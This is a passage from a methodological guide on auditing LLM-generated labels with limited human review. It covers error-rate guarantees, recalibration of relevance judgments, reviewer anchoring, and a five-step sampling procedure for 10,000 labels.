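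*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) uses a looser rule. With an error limit of α, each accepted item that the human agrees with counts −α and each dispute counts 1 − α. The threshold is set to accept as many items as possible while keeping the total at −1 or less. At a limit of 10%, 100 accepted items can then include nine disputes instead of five. The guarantee is weaker because it holds on average over possible calibration samples, so an unlucky sample can exceed the limit. Measured error at the 10% limit was between 9.7% and 9.9%.

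*HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) sends each item to a fast LLM, a slower reasoning LLM or a person, and limits the error rate of the finished data set, counting human labels as correct. If half of the items go to people, a 5% limit on the whole data set allows a 10% error rate among the LLM-labeled items.

| Method | What stays under the limit | How firm the promise is | Measured saving |
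|---|---|---|---|
| Jung and colleagues | Disputes among accepted labels | Holds for at least 90% of calibration samples | No human needed for 55.7% of summary pairs at a 10% limit |
| Badshah and colleagues | Disputes among accepted labels | Holds on average | Up to 2.4 times as many accepted as with simpler methods |
| Zeng and colleagues | Errors in the whole data set | Holds for at least 95% of calibration samples | 46% to 86% lower cost at a 5% limit |

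*HyPAC* measured its savings on exam questions, mathematics, logic puzzles and programming, using known answers in place of human labels. The savings also depend on counting one expert label as equivalent to 32,768 tokens of LLM output.

These guarantees hold even with a weak suspicion score, because the calibration sample reveals the weakness and leads to a stricter threshold, which sends more items to people. In the example with 2,000 disputed labels out of 10,000, a random score leaves 20% of the accepted labels disputed at every threshold, so none can be accepted under a 10% limit. Under the bell-curve assumption, and before any safety margin, about 7% of the labels could be accepted using a score with a ROC-AUC of 0.61, and about 53% using one with 0.73. Zeng and colleagues saw this effect on logic puzzles, using an earlier method that chooses only between the fast LLM and a person.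 Token probabilities and stated confidence both kept errors under the 5% limit, but token probabilities saved 44% of the cost and stated confidence saved 1%.

All three methods assume that the calibration items and the later items come from the same population. This assumption fails if the calibration sample consists of flagged labels or if a new topic appears halfway through the project. The limit also applies to the accepted labels as a group, so the rate for sarcastic posts could still be well above it. The calibration sample also has to be large. Jung and colleagues used 500 human-labelled items, which would take half of the review budget in the example, and Badshah and colleagues used 1,000, which would take all of it. These methods suit projects with hundreds of thousands of labels better than projects with ten thousand.

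A smaller sample can still set a useful threshold, though without a formal guarantee. In *Reliable Annotations with Less Effort*, Tavakoli and Zamani (2025) had four LLMs rate the follow-up questions that a search engine asks about vague queries. They used human labels for 10% of the data to set the threshold, and flagged ratings for human review when the models' confidence was low on average or varied widely between models. This reduced the human work by 24% to 45% with little loss of quality.

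### Updating the ranking during the review

Each human label also helps show where the LLM goes wrong, which can guide what to check next. In *LLM-Assisted Relevance Assessments*, Takehi, Voorhees and colleagues (2025) use this to label whether documents are relevant to a search topic. People first check the documents for which the LLM's two most probable labels are closest in probability. After each human label, a logistic regression re-estimates how the LLM's probabilities translate into human judgments. If the LLM overestimates relevance, documents that it calls relevant with a probability of 0.8 may really have about an even chance of being relevant, so people check those next. At the end, the regression also corrects the labels that nobody checked.

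A rank correlation measured how well the finished labels ranked competing search systems, with 1 meaning the correct order. On one collection of 86,829 items, the LLM's labels alone scored 0.788. Checking about 1,360 items raised this to 0.789 with random selection, 0.794 with the unadjusted probabilities, and between 0.868 and 0.882 with recalibration. Most of the gain from recalibration must come from correcting the unchecked labels, since 1,360 checks cover under 2% of the data. On a larger collection, where the LLM already scored 0.948, recalibration and the unadjusted probabilities both reached 0.951.

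Rewriting the prompt was about as effective. On the first collection, a different prompt raised the LLM's score from 0.788 to 0.871 with no human labels in the final data. A project should therefore try a few prompts on its audit sample before spending much on review.

Wayfair's system also learns from human labels, but before review starts. A small model, trained on 6,550 human-labelled examples, predicts whether a cheap LLM setting and a reasoning setting will each label an image correctly. People review the images that both settings seem likely to get wrong. With 21.7% of images under review, overall accuracy was 82.8%, counting the reviewers as correct. Reviewing the same share at random would have given about 75%. But a simple rule based on the models' stated confidence reached 82.0% with 20.0% under review, so the trained model mainly lowered the cost of reasoning rather than improving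 selection. For four subjective rules out of the 11 image rules, such as whether the product is the main focus, both settings failed on 14% to 17% of images. They never both failed on rules such as "no text". Rewriting the subjective rules may help more than reviewing more images.

### Reviewers who see the LLM's label first

All these calculations assume that reviewers give the label they would have given without seeing the LLM's. Showing them the LLM's label first can anchor their judgment. If reviewers then accept 30% of the labels they would have disputed on their own, the thousand checks in the example find 350 disputed labels instead of 500, and an audit sample gives a base rate of 14% instead of 20%. The project therefore keeps more bad labels and underestimates its error rate.

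*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found anchoring among crowdworkers who saw LLM suggestions on a deliberately ambiguous task, but leaves open whether experts would resist it better. *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021) concludes that its student annotators stayed critical of a model's suggestions. They accepted 68% to 73% of them, and the rate held steady over two rounds. The acceptance rate is weak evidence for that conclusion, because a careful reader would also accept about 70% of suggestions if 70% were right. Complaints about the suggestions are weak evidence too. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), annotators who worked with LLM labels found them too broad but still valued the time saved.

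*Bias in the Loop* (2025) hypothesises that people correct fewer labels when correcting them takes more work, and that the first three suggestions affect how much they trust the rest. A blind review avoids both problems because the reviewer sees no suggestions and picks every label from the same list.

### A procedure

For 10,000 labels and 1,000 checks, a reasonable plan is:

1. Draw 300 labels at random and have a person label those items without seeing the LLM's answer. If they dispute 60, the base rate is 20%, give or take 4.5 percentage points. Revise the prompt or the labelling rules now if the disputes point to an obvious gap, then relabel everything and draw a new sample.
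2. Compute every suspicion score the project can afford on those 300 items, along with the baseline that uses only the assigned label. With 60 disputed items, differences in ROC-AUC of a few hundredths are noise, so choose the cheapest score that isn't clearly worse than the others.
3. Rank the remaining labels and set aside up to 600 checks for the top of the list. Work down it in batches of 100 and record the share of disputed labels in each. Once a batch is close to the base rate, the ranking has stopped helping, and the remaining checks are better spent on a larger audit.
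4. Keep the review blind. Mix some randomly drawn labels into each batch so that reviewers don't expect every item to be wrong, and record which items came from which draw.
5. Spend at least 100 checks on a random sample of the labels that the ranking left alone, including the random ones from step 4. Weight each checked label by the inverse of its selection probability, and report the new estimate of how many unchecked labels are still disputed, with its interval.
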